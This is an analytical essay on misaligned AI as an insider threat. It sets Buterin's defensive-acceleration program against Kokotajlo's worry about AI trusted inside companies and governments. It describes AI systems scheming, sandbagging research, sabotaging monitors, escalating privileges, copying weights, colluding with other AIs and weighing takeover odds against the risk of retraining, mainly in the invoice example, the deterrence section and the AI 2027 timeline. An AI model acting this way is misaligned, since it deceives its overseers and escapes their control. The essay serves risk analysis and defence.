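# Perimeter Defense and Misaligned AI Already Inside Trusted Institutions

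## What perimeter defense means when AI systems are inside

Perimeter defense protects a system, building or network by keeping unauthorized parties out. A fence with a guarded gate is an old form. In computing, the usual forms are logins, firewalls, which block network traffic that their rules do not allow, and software patches, which remove flaws that intruders could use to bypass a login. Making a target harder to attack is called hardening, and it is not limited to computers. An office that filters its air against pathogens, for example, has hardened the people who work there.

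Perimeter defenses separate those who may enter an institution from those who may not, so they offer much less protection against someone the institution has already let in. Banks, armies and intelligence services have had this problem for as long as they have had staff. It now extends to artificial intelligence because companies and governments give AI systems accounts, credentials and tasks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can use tools and act on its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent needs access to do this for an employer, and the employer grants it. If the agent then turns out to pursue something its makers never intended, it is already inside the perimeter.

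### Insiders and authorized access

The US government has had a formal definition of the human version of this problem since 2012. An executive order of October 2011 created the National Insider Threat Task Force after WikiLeaks released thousands of classified documents, according to the task force's fact sheet. The order led to a policy in November 2012, and both appear in the task force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). The policy defines an insider as any person with authorized access to a US government resource, whether personnel, facilities, information, equipment, networks or systems. It defines the insider threat as the threat that this person "will use her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to the country's security. The policy still underlies federal programs, and the task force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) is a manual for meeting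 its twenty-six minimum standards.

Authorized access is access the institution granted on purpose, so using it breaks no barrier. An analyst with the right clearance who opens a classified file has not broken in, whatever she does with it afterwards.

The words "wittingly or unwittingly" extend the definition to insiders who mean no harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), separates the negligent insider, who ignores messages to install a security patch, from the accidental one, who sends a confidential document to a mistyped address, and from the one who means harm, for gain or out of a grievance. The task force's fact sheet adds the employee whom an adversary deceives into serving its ends. Only deliberate harm needs a motive, so an institution can apply the definition to a language model without settling the dispute over whether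 such models have intentions. If the system used access that the institution gave it, and that use threatened harm, the case meets every part of the definition but one.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the AI testing organization Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out that most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an AI model with the same access may fall outside them. They reduce the official definition to two elements, authorized access and actions that can damage national security, and argue that AI models in sensitive government posts can meet both.

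The idea also applies to private firms with little change. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, a US government page for organizations of any kind, gives a version of the task force's definition in which the harm is to the insider's own organization, such as theft of its technology or damage to its equipment. CISA's list of possible insiders already includes contractors, vendors and repair staff. An insider, then, is a person or AI system that an institution has authorized to access its systems, information, money or decisions. An insider's permissions are the specific things it may read, change, spend or approve.

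### Misalignment and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behavior depart from what its developers or deployers intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen without anyone intending harm. Sometimes developers reward a goal that is a poor stand-in for the one they have in mind. In one experiment, AI systems trained on people's ratings of their answers grew more persuasive to the raters without getting more answers right. Sometimes the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That agent would pass any test in which the coin stayed put, so vetting an AI system before trusting it can miss this kind of misalignment.

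In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive and lasting power that humans cannot take back. The closest official term is "loss of control", which Bengio and colleagues use for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it could plausibly result even in human extinction.

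An AI would need three things to undermine human control: the capabilities to do it, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Insider access is part of the deployment. Bengio and colleagues break a deployment down into the importance of the systems the AI touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions, such as executing code and initiating financial transactions. The people who deploy an AI choose all three aspects of the deployment, at least at the start.

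Most insider incidents would fall far short of a takeover. A company can absorb the loss from a leaked file or stolen money. But a trusted system with legitimate access and the wrong goal might also exist in places where nobody could absorb the loss.

### Defensive accelerationism

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a prominent program for hardening the world against such outcomes. Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, launched it in November 2023 with "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack and that spread power. He sorts them into four domains. Physical defense includes resilient infrastructure such as the Starlink satellite network (Wiblin and Harris, 2024, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and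 how to regulate AI*). Biological defense includes vaccines and clean indoor air, cyber defense includes software with mathematical proofs of its security, and information defense includes tools that help people judge what they read. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, matches three of the domains to ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. The aim is technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'".

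A program with that aim may already have dealt with the untrustworthy insider, depending on which perimeter is meant.

### Two perimeters

"Perimeter" can mean two kinds of defense. One surrounds a single institution and consists of its firewall, badges and logins. The other is the sum of the defenses spread across a society, such as filtered air in many buildings, secure software on many devices, police forces that answer to different authorities, and clinics that can make a vaccine locally. Buterin's program is mostly about these society-wide defenses, while the objection that the AI is already inside is, in its plainest form, about the institution's own perimeter. Anyone who confuses the two can wrongly infer that hardening society is pointless because the AI has access to an institution, or that this access is harmless because society is hardened.

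An AI agent is an insider only in relation to a particular organization. An agent that handles purchasing at firm A is an insider there, but it is an outsider at firm B, which has never given it an account, and it would have to get past B's firewall. It can still use its position at A to hurt B, for example by sending B false invoices on A's letterhead. The broader of the two definitions in the *insider threat* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, includes harm to "other organizations". But this attack works only if B's staff believe the invoices, because the agent can't pay itself from B's account.

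Firms A and B may both use the same AI model, as separate copies with separate credentials. A fault in the model would then put a faulty insider in each firm. This is a correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a model, a training method or a supplier. Institutions also run the society-wide defenses, so those defenses have insiders too. A laboratory that watches for new viruses, for example, has employees, and may have AI agents, with authorized access to its alarms.

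Buterin acknowledges this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). His defenses require that physical security stay with local authorities, "human or AI", that are not all controlled by the most powerful system, and that this system cannot hack everyone else's defenses at once. So the wide perimeter can survive an insider in one or several places, but is at risk if the same insider is nearly everywhere.

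The essay he was answering, AI 2027, describes something close to that. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario in April 2025. In one of its endings, the US government deploys a misaligned AI throughout the military and among policymakers to improve decisions and efficiency, so the AI gets inside without anyone breaking in.

### One fraudulent invoice, paid twice

To see which defenses an insider meets, suppose a furniture maker loses $40,000 to a shell company that supplied nothing. Five controls are meant to prevent such a payment: a firewall around the network, a login on the payment software, an up-to-date patch on that software, a $25,000 limit on any single payment, and a rule that a second employee must approve the first payments to a new supplier.

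An outside hacker has no account and sits in another country. The firewall blocks connections from his machine to the payment server, so he must first control a machine inside the network, perhaps the laptop of an employee who opened a malicious attachment. From there he can reach the login page, where he needs a clerk's password and probably a code from the clerk's phone. Failing that, he can look for a flaw in the payment software that would let him skip the login, but the patch has closed the one he knows about. If he does get the clerk's credentials, he has only the clerk's permissions, and $40,000 is over the limit. He can split the sum into two payments of $20,000, but the supplier is still new, and a second employee still has to approve.

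The company installed the AI agent to read invoices, match them to purchase orders and pay them. The agent runs behind the firewall, or through a connection that the firewall's rules expressly allow. The login accepts its credentials because the company issued them for this purpose. Patching the payment software doesn't stop the agent either, because it uses the software as designed and doesn't need a flaw. Three of the five controls therefore don't stop the agent, even though all three are working correctly.

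| Control | Outside hacker | AI agent authorized to pay invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Must find a way around it | Already has a permitted connection |
| Login | Must steal credentials | Has its own valid credentials |
| Software patch | Closes a route around the login | Makes no difference; the agent needs no flaw |
| Spending limit | Blocks $40,000, but not two payments of $20,000 | Blocks $40,000, but not two payments of $20,000 |
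| Second approval | Must deceive the approver | Must get past the approver, who may rely on the agent's own paperwork |

That leaves the company relying mostly on the second approval, which is weaker than it looks. The approver decides based on a file that the agent may have put together. If the approver is another copy of the same model, two approvals may provide little more protection than one.

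The payment takes the same route through the five controls whatever the agent's reason for making it. A forged invoice may have fooled the agent. Its training may have rewarded it for clearing the queue, so that it learned to approve doubtful invoices. Or the payee may be a front that rents out servers, and the agent may be buying computing power for a goal that nobody gave it. Only the last case has much to do with takeover. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI with access to cloud computing, unlike a customer service chatbot, has chances to create new computing resources or to copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

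The agent has an advantage only within its permissions. If it tries to raise its own spending limit by getting into an administrator's account, it is no longer using authorized access, and it faces the same login and patch that the hacker faced. Pistillo and colleagues list "covert privilege escalation", meaning a model's attempt to reach a restricted tool in secret, among the behaviors that researchers have observed in experiments. A company that grants an agent fewer permissions therefore gets more use out of its ordinary barriers, because a misbehaving agent has to start acting like an intruder sooner. The money also has to pass through the furniture maker's bank, which may hold an odd payment to a new account, and the agent has no permissions inside the bank's own systems.

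### Three positions

Buterin proposes hardening the outside world, to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", so that even a very powerful misaligned AI could not count on winning. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, worries first about the inside. He thinks humanity's position is already grim if the first AI far beyond human ability is deceptive and has the trust of its maker and the US government. Pistillo and colleagues would treat AI systems as insiders, testing them for the specific role, monitoring them while they work, and limiting the damage they can do if testing and monitoring miss something.

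## The case for hardening the outside world

In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin accepts most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes the ending. He expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027 but doesn't press the point, and he leaves aside whether such an AI would be dangerous by default. He focuses on whether a dangerous AI, in the powerful position that AI 2027 gives it, could kill everyone. In the scenario, it does so in mid-2030 by spreading a dozen silent pathogens through major cities, triggering them with a chemical spray and sending drones after the survivors. Buterin thinks such an attack could easily fail, at least in part, and that this would matter even if humanity had no hope of a clean win.

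### Defenses that improve along with the attacker

Buterin's main complaint is that only one side makes progress in the scenario. The leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power within a few years, while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. Yet the scenario also has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and a civilization that can cure aging can presumably also filter indoor air. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings by then.

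This assumes that a second-strongest AI exists and works for the defenders, which Kokotajlo doubts, and that it is not too far behind the strongest. Tom Davidson, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, thought a lag of six months might be fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over would both take years. That seems right for air filters but less so for software, where an attacker can use a newly found flaw the same day.

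### The arithmetic of an airborne attack

Buterin works out his biological case in numbers. They concern R0, the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect when nobody is immune. If defenses push the number below 1, an outbreak dies out. He guesses that filtering, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they quarantine at once, might give a factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the immune defenses of the nose and lungs might give 1.5. The factors multiply:

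4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin rounds this to "perhaps 10-20x" and says it would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. That is true only near the top of his range, because textbook estimates put the R0 of measles at 12 to 18, so containing it in a population without immunity could take about an eighteenfold cut. The three factors are illustrations rather than measurements, though he thinks they are far below what is physically possible.

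They also assume that nearly everyone has the defenses. If each measure instead reaches a random half of the people or places it is meant for, cleaner air leaves half of all transmission untouched and cuts the other half to a quarter of its old level. Overall transmission then falls to 62.5% of its old level, a reduction by a factor of only 1.6.

| Measure | Reduction with full coverage | Reduction with half coverage |
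|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| Fast quarantine | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| Immune support | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| All three | 18 times | about 2.9 times |

Half coverage would not quite contain a disease in which each case infects three others. Most of the benefit therefore comes from covering the last buildings and people, which is a problem for a program that relies on voluntary, local effort. Buterin had sketched a way around this in January 2025, in a story about an outbreak in 2042. In the story, about 60% of people follow a simple protocol of putting on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and staying home if they test positive. That is enough because filters in most buildings have already cut transmission heavily without requiring people to cooperate.

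Some of the three measures would withstand an insider better than others. An air filter keeps working no matter who controls the health ministry. Fast quarantine needs a test that detects the pathogen. The usual PCR test can't detect a new one because it finds only known genetic sequences, so Buterin wants devices that sequence whatever is in the air. Somebody has to run those devices and raise the alarm. If an AI with authorized access to the alarm suppressed it, the factor of 3 would disappear, and the total would drop from 18 to 6.

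Buterin admits that none of this covers mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). He argues that neither offers the sudden, complete victory the scenario requires, and that it is easier to see how defenders could match them.

### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin argues that defenders will beat hackers in the long run, a view he concedes is more optimistic than most experts'. In the short run, an attacker with a superhuman bug finder that nobody else has will find many bugs. Once such tools are widely available, developers can run them on every new version before release, leaving attackers little to find. As evidence, he cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from an AI-generated survey, and the spread of sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it can't compromise the whole machine.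 He expects some bugs to survive, because code never captures everything people intend and because nobody will pay to perfect unimportant software, but he thinks neither reason applies to the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent AI copies can't produce secure code for those systems, superintelligence must be much weaker than AI 2027 supposes.

Events in 2026 have borne out the part about the short run. In October, several groups using an OpenAI model found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, that let an attacker take over the computer running a website. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that the plan was to ship the fix before announcing the flaw, but the fix came out more than six hours early. Attackers had started before either the fix or the announcement. According to *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for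 Machine Speed* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), Amazon's security team saw attempts to exploit the bugs four days before the public disclosure. Ezra and Zhang write for a venture capital firm's newsletter and have products in mind, but they plausibly argue that turning a bug into a working attack became easy in 2025 and 2026, while patching did not get faster.

People disagree about whether the long run will look better. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, gives two reasons for doubt. First, no program or specification perfectly states what people want, so even a mathematical proof of correctness leaves room for error. Buterin had already granted this for ordinary software. Saxe's second reason is harder for Buterin to answer. Modern programs are parts of larger systems that run across several organizations, which don't show each other their code, so nobody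 can verify the whole. A water utility could have flawless software on its pumps and still take instructions from a cloud service the utility has never inspected. Ellis (2026), in *Dichotomies*, believes AI could rewrite much of today's software within eighteen months but doesn't believe anyone could deploy the new versions that fast.

To resist persuasion, Buterin wants a less uniform information ecosystem and AI that runs on a person's own device and is loyal to that person. He cites a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone as an early example. A citizen facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI analyst only slightly less capable than the persuader. Buterin doubts that everyone would adopt such tools in time. But if the important decisions are made within a few years, he thinks it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who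 make them, many of whom already consult more than one AI.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, that defenses of this kind tend not to get built in advance. He asked why, if defensive AI stays ahead, nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. The loyal assistant also needs defending. In an April 2026 post, Buterin himself cited research that found malicious instructions in about 15% of the add-on "skills" that AI agents use, and he warned that models may contain hidden backdoors, as crypto.news' *Vitalik Buterin warns of AI security risks, pushes for local-first systems* reports. He proposed running models locally, confining them in sandboxes, and having both a human and an AI confirm actions. These are in effect insider controls, since an assistant that reads someone's mail is an insider on that person's phone.

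### Why a partial failure might deter

Buterin writes that even with all of these defenses in place, a full biological war with a superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous. But he argues that a high probability of an attack failing even in part would discourage an AI "that already occupies a powerful position in the world" from trying. This part of his argument applies most directly to an insider, because an insider has a position to lose.

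Suppose an AI values a complete takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 because humans would shut it down, and its present position at 80. It would then gain by attacking only if its chance of success were above 80%. Defenses that lowered that chance from 95% to 60% would deter it, even though an attack would still probably succeed. If the AI valued its present position at only 20, it would gain by attacking at any chance above 20%, so the same defenses would not deter it.

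The deterrent is strongest against an AI that is content with its current position, and weak against one that expects its developer to retrain or replace it soon. It also depends on the AI's goals, because a system that cares only about controlling everything would put little value on any position short of that.

Deterrence may also only delay an attack, because an AI whose influence grows each year may do best to wait until its odds improve. Defenders would then have to use the extra time. Some misaligned systems, such as the coin-collecting agent that kept going to the wrong spot, can't be deterred because they don't weigh their chances of success at all.

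Kokotajlo grants that the defenses might prevent the AI from winning with a single strike, but not that they would stop it from winning the war that followed. Buterin supposes that the prospect of a messy war would itself deter the AI, which would make Kokotajlo's objection less important. But the objection is a serious one if the AI expects to win that war too.

### Three preconditions

Buterin says these defenses depend on three conditions. Physical security must be in the hands of local authorities that are not all puppets of the leading AI, that AI must be unable to disable everyone else's defenses at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to build defenses.

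The first precondition is that misaligned AI is not already inside the institutions being defended. Suppose fifty cities, each with its own police force and budget, all buy dispatch software and patrol drones from one vendor, whose products run on one AI model. The cities are separate authorities on paper, but if the model is misaligned, it has authorized access in all fifty, and no filter or patch removes that access. Purchasing and staffing decisions made long before any attack determine whether the precondition holds.

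Buterin says this condition "could go both ways". Some police forces today have a strong national command and others are local. He expects the needs of the AI era to reshape physical security entirely, and choices made in the next few years to decide the outcome. Governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, or they might choose open-source tools and locally built ones. His conclusion that "we need to just make the right choice" is thin support for a condition on which the rest depends. He defends the other two conditions at length, because he thinks pessimists wrongly treat them as hopeless, but he gives no reason to expect that governments will make the right choice here.

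Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, suggested a version that might work inside a national military, in which the government buys AI from several companies so that different units run on different systems. He thought the deeper problem was that AIs with entirely separate origins might all be misaligned and cooperate against humans. Davidson replied that a single defector could report the others in exchange for a deal with the humans, though neither he nor Finnveden considered the question settled.

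The same worry applies to *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, which analyzes whether defensive AI could counter an AI capable of takeover. It distinguishes a sudden "blitz", which exploits existing weaknesses, from a slower takeover in which the AI becomes part of many systems before striking. Hardening is well suited to the blitz, but in the slower case the attacker may have had years of authorized access to the defenses.

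The second precondition, which seems to concern only the outside world, can also fail everywhere at once if the defenses share a part. PHP is one such part, and cryptography is a bigger one, since it protects passwords and messages and lets a computer check that a software update is genuine. Buterin warned in October 2026 that advances in AI could weaken it (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). By early December, US security agencies and eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had issued joint statements about recent advances in breaking codes. They urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to withstand quantum computers (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*). If fifty cities rely on the same cipher and it is broken, they are all exposed together and lack the independence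 that Buterin's argument needs. Fortunately, people can replace a cipher, as the agencies and companies advised.

An AI could keep defenses from being built without deceiving the whole public. For example, an AI adviser drafting a health ministry's budget could leave out air sensors and give a sensible reason. This is why Buterin wants officials to have a second AI, from a different provider, that can read the same budget.

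### Remedies, and the military exception

Most of Buterin's remedies aim to keep these conditions true: local control of physical security, open-source tools that a city can inspect and run itself, AI loyal to its user, and no developer far ahead of the rest. He thinks defense is unrealistic precisely in worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore objects to building one dominant AI, making sure it is aligned, and helping it win. If the alignment turned out to be faulty, the plan would already have removed the means of resisting. He also supports slowing superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced chips, and he does not think releasing a model openly excuses speeding up frontier development.

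An earlier proposal by Buterin, from January 2025, would use legal liability to encourage hardening. If an AI took over equipment, for example by hacking it, and used it to cause catastrophic harm, the equipment's owners or operators would be liable. A hospital network or a DNA-synthesis company would then have a financial reason to secure its machines. The proposal leaves open what a company would owe if it had voluntarily given the AI control of the equipment.

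Buterin returned to the subject on November 28, 2026, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, claiming only "medium confidence" in his views. The essay answers Scott Alexander, one of the people behind AI 2027, who had defended what he calls Plan C. Under that plan, the AI companies most concerned with safety race to build a lead, pause among themselves when the technology becomes truly dangerous, and spend the remaining time making one AI safe. Buterin replies that every group believes itself to be the good one, so the plan amounts in practice to ordinary racing. But Alexander's first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, as he says in a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026).

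Buterin's alternative is to spread defensive AI tools so widely that no organization holds a decisive advantage. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights across several jurisdictions, so that no organization could control the full set. The sandbox goes beyond hardening the outside world because it restricts the makers of the most powerful AI.

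In his January 2025 essay, Buterin called militaries the actors most likely to be responsible for an AI catastrophe, and noted that governments by default exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. Six months later he warned that political pressure would probably tie a dominant AI tightly to military uses, which would make many methods of aligning it less likely to work. An AI inside a national military would also have authorized access to the force that local defenses are least able to resist, since clean air and secure software do little against an army. Buterin wants to prevent this situation by ensuring that militaries get no exemption from any treaty on advanced hardware.

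### Threats with no inside position

The case for hardening would hold even if Buterin were wrong about AI 2027, because many dangerous uses of AI don't involve a trusted position. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. On average, these models trail the most capable closed ones by about three months, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI cited in CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*. *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that such a model can belong to its user, but nobody can then stop criminals from using it. Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets much the same freedom, because the developer's monitoring, spending limits and off switch don't apply to the stolen copy.

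The gap between closed and open models matters because closed models may already have dangerous hacking abilities. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models might have hacking abilities at the "critical" level, the highest on the scale that the company uses to rate dangers. If open models kept to their average three-month lag in hacking, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by about November. The lag in hacking may be different, since the average comes from Epoch AI's index, which measures general ability. Even a year's lag would leave little time to secure the world's hospitals and power companies. Perfect vetting of every AI at every leading laboratory would not protect those hospitals from a criminal who runs a downloaded model, or from a lagging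 developer that skips the vetting.

Mowshowitz writes that at a small conference in October, many people who work on these problems predicted that AI agents would make the internet severely hostile within six to twelve months. Some thought people might have to assume that any connected phone was compromised. These were informal opinions rather than measurements, though the PHP flaw became public within days of the conference.

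Open models add to both the threat and the defense. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin argues that public weights reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. But *The Dual-Use Gap* points out that even if defensive AI improves faster than offensive AI, small organizations, local governments and volunteer software maintainers may lack the tools, expertise or staff to benefit. Buterin would entrust physical security to some of these local governments, so his program has to equip them before it can rely on them.

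An AI with inside access to one institution can also attack others from outside. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running began hacking other companies. Those companies had given the agents no access and had only their own defenses to stop them.

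## The case that the decisive risk is already inside

Kokotajlo doubts that the defenders would have a strong AI on their side. In July 2025, on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers debate AI risk, he challenged Buterin to write a version of *AI 2027* in which the misaligned AIs fail to take over "despite having successfully convinced corporate and political leadership to trust them".

He also objected to the slogan about armoring the sheep. He pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that the world may be able to live with some misaligned AIs, but not if they include the most powerful ones.

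The argument behind his challenge has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies use their most capable AI systems internally before anyone outside gets them.
2. Companies trust these systems before anyone can verify the systems' goals.
3. Trust brings access to code, money and decisions.
4. The same systems come to build and run the defenses.
5. So a misaligned system can gain power by appointment, without breaking in anywhere.

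### Companies use their best systems first

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, often before any public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, gathered what little was publicly known about it. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and a speech model called Voice Engine for more than a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

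Stix and colleagues expected companies to withhold more of their AI systems from release over time. An AI that can do the work of AI researchers may earn its maker more by doing research than by serving customers, and a company that releases its best model also helps its competitors. Some systems might therefore never be released.

The evidence since then is mixed. According to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on February 24, 2026, and released it only six weeks later, on April 7. But Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a "Model 2" that the company had apparently not released. Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the model might be specialized for internal work, or too capable or dangerous to release. The premise holds in either case, because it requires only that internal use comes first.

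Companies can use an AI model internally before releasing it, but many safety policies focus on the release. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, criticized this in its January 2025 piece *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR compares such policies to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Testing before sale makes sense for those products because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI can endanger the public while it is still on its maker's servers. Thieves can steal its weights, and employees can misuse it in secret. An AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or persuade people to help it. If the company has already been using the model for months, a test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this.

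METR prefers to compare AI companies with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which have to take strict precautions long before they have a product. Besides tests before release, it wants companies to forecast dangerous capabilities before training and to test for them before widespread internal use at the latest. Training is also harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them.

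Ambiguous wording can leave a company's internal use of AI outside the rules. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has promised to show its models to a British government institute before "deployment", but it counts only external deployment, so the institute never sees the important ones. Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read as covering internal use, though a company's lawyers could presumably argue for a narrower reading.

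### Trust runs ahead of verification

METR's argument about timing is convincing, but testing earlier helps only if the tests can find the problem. Testers can measure whether a model is able to write malware, but establishing what it would do with a freedom it has never had is much harder.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a fictional model called Agent-3. Its behavior in tests fits three hypotheses equally well: it has absorbed the company's written principles, it will act differently once circumstances change, or it is plotting and waiting for an opportunity. Most people who know about the model believe the reassuring first hypothesis because they have no specific evidence for the other two. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model would pass them under all three.

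Researchers call it "scheming" when an AI covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. Stix and colleagues note that a consistent schemer would by definition be hard to detect, because it would try to avoid detection. As of April 2025, they could point only to incompetent scheming in controlled experiments.

Stix and colleagues also suspected that companies check internal systems less thoroughly than public ones. A company has commercial reasons to make a public model safe and reliable, and weaker ones for a tool that only its staff use. Safeguards often reduce a model's usefulness, so staff may want fewer of them. Researchers sometimes work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was speculation, because companies had published so little.

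METR, an outside organization, has since studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that those agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

METR has also examined Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe enough to use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. But METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey had little value as evidence about risk because of its sample size,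 its framing and its coarse questions.

The premise therefore holds, but it is less damning than it sounds, because employers also trust people whose motives they cannot yet verify. They manage this by granting trust in stages. The danger arises when a company gives an AI system access faster than it can check how the system uses that access.

### How trust turns into access

Stix and colleagues sort the permissions an AI may hold into reading, writing and executing. A system that reviews a company's code may be able to read the code for training new models and the code for security and oversight. A system that writes code shapes the next model, and one that can execute its own changes may do so without waiting for a human reviewer. Stix and colleagues warn that, without firm limits, a company could let an AI alter its own weights or the mechanisms that monitor it.

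They had no public evidence of which permissions companies granted. The premise is now easy to accept for code, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic says Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. Access to money and decisions may come less directly. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 starts by suggesting how the company should allocate its resources and manage its relationship with the government, and its influence grows because its short-term advice turns out well. If managers accept nearly every recommendation, an adviser with no formal power is close to making the decisions.

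The premise about defenses is strongest inside AI companies. Stix and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's expectation that AI will perform "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". If that happens, AI systems will help design the tests and monitors meant to catch AI systems. The premise is weaker for society's wider defenses, because a company that makes air filters in another country may use a different AI, or none.

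*AI Behind Closed Doors* combines these premises in a scenario about AI research. A company unknowingly puts a scheming AI to work on developing better AI. The work goes faster, so the company gives the system more computing power and autonomy. Human researchers do a smaller share of the work and understand less of it. The system helps build a more capable successor, which takes over as researcher, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle can give the AI more resources and weaken human oversight. Governments see little of this because the company doesn't have to make any of the new systems public.

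The scenario doesn't require an AI that has power as a final goal. Stix and colleagues rely on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. For example, a system trained to finish year-long research projects would have a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish them if somebody switches it off.

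But the cycle works only if the scheming system can pass its goals on to its successor, and it may be no better at this than its makers were. *AI 2027* acknowledges the problem. Its misaligned Agent-4 starts with the same poor understanding of AI goals that humans have, and solves the problem only because 300,000 copies work on it at sixty times human speed. A less capable schemer might have good reason to delay its own replacement, and a company could notice the delay.

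### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario, so it can show whether the argument yields a coherent story and which steps require a break-in, but not that any of this will happen. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, by about two months when the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues developing its AI.

| Date | What happens | Barrier broken or role used? |
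|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which does OpenBrain's AI research and runs its cybersecurity, deliberately does poor work on research that might expose it | Uses its role; violates honesty rules |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite warning signs | Keeps its role |
| October–November 2027 | Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests | Uses its role as designer |
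| November 2027 | Agent-5 sabotages a monitoring system that it largely designed | Uses its role to defeat a control |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises powerful members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders, and trades favors among them | Uses its role, except for possible blackmail |
| 2028 | Agent-5 makes a secret deal with DeepCent's AI | Unclear; the authors don't explain how the two communicate |
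| 2028 | US military leaders deploy Agent-5 widely, and it directs the building of robot factories | Receives new roles |
| 2029 | A treaty replaces both countries' AIs with Consensus-1, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals | Receives a new role through deception |
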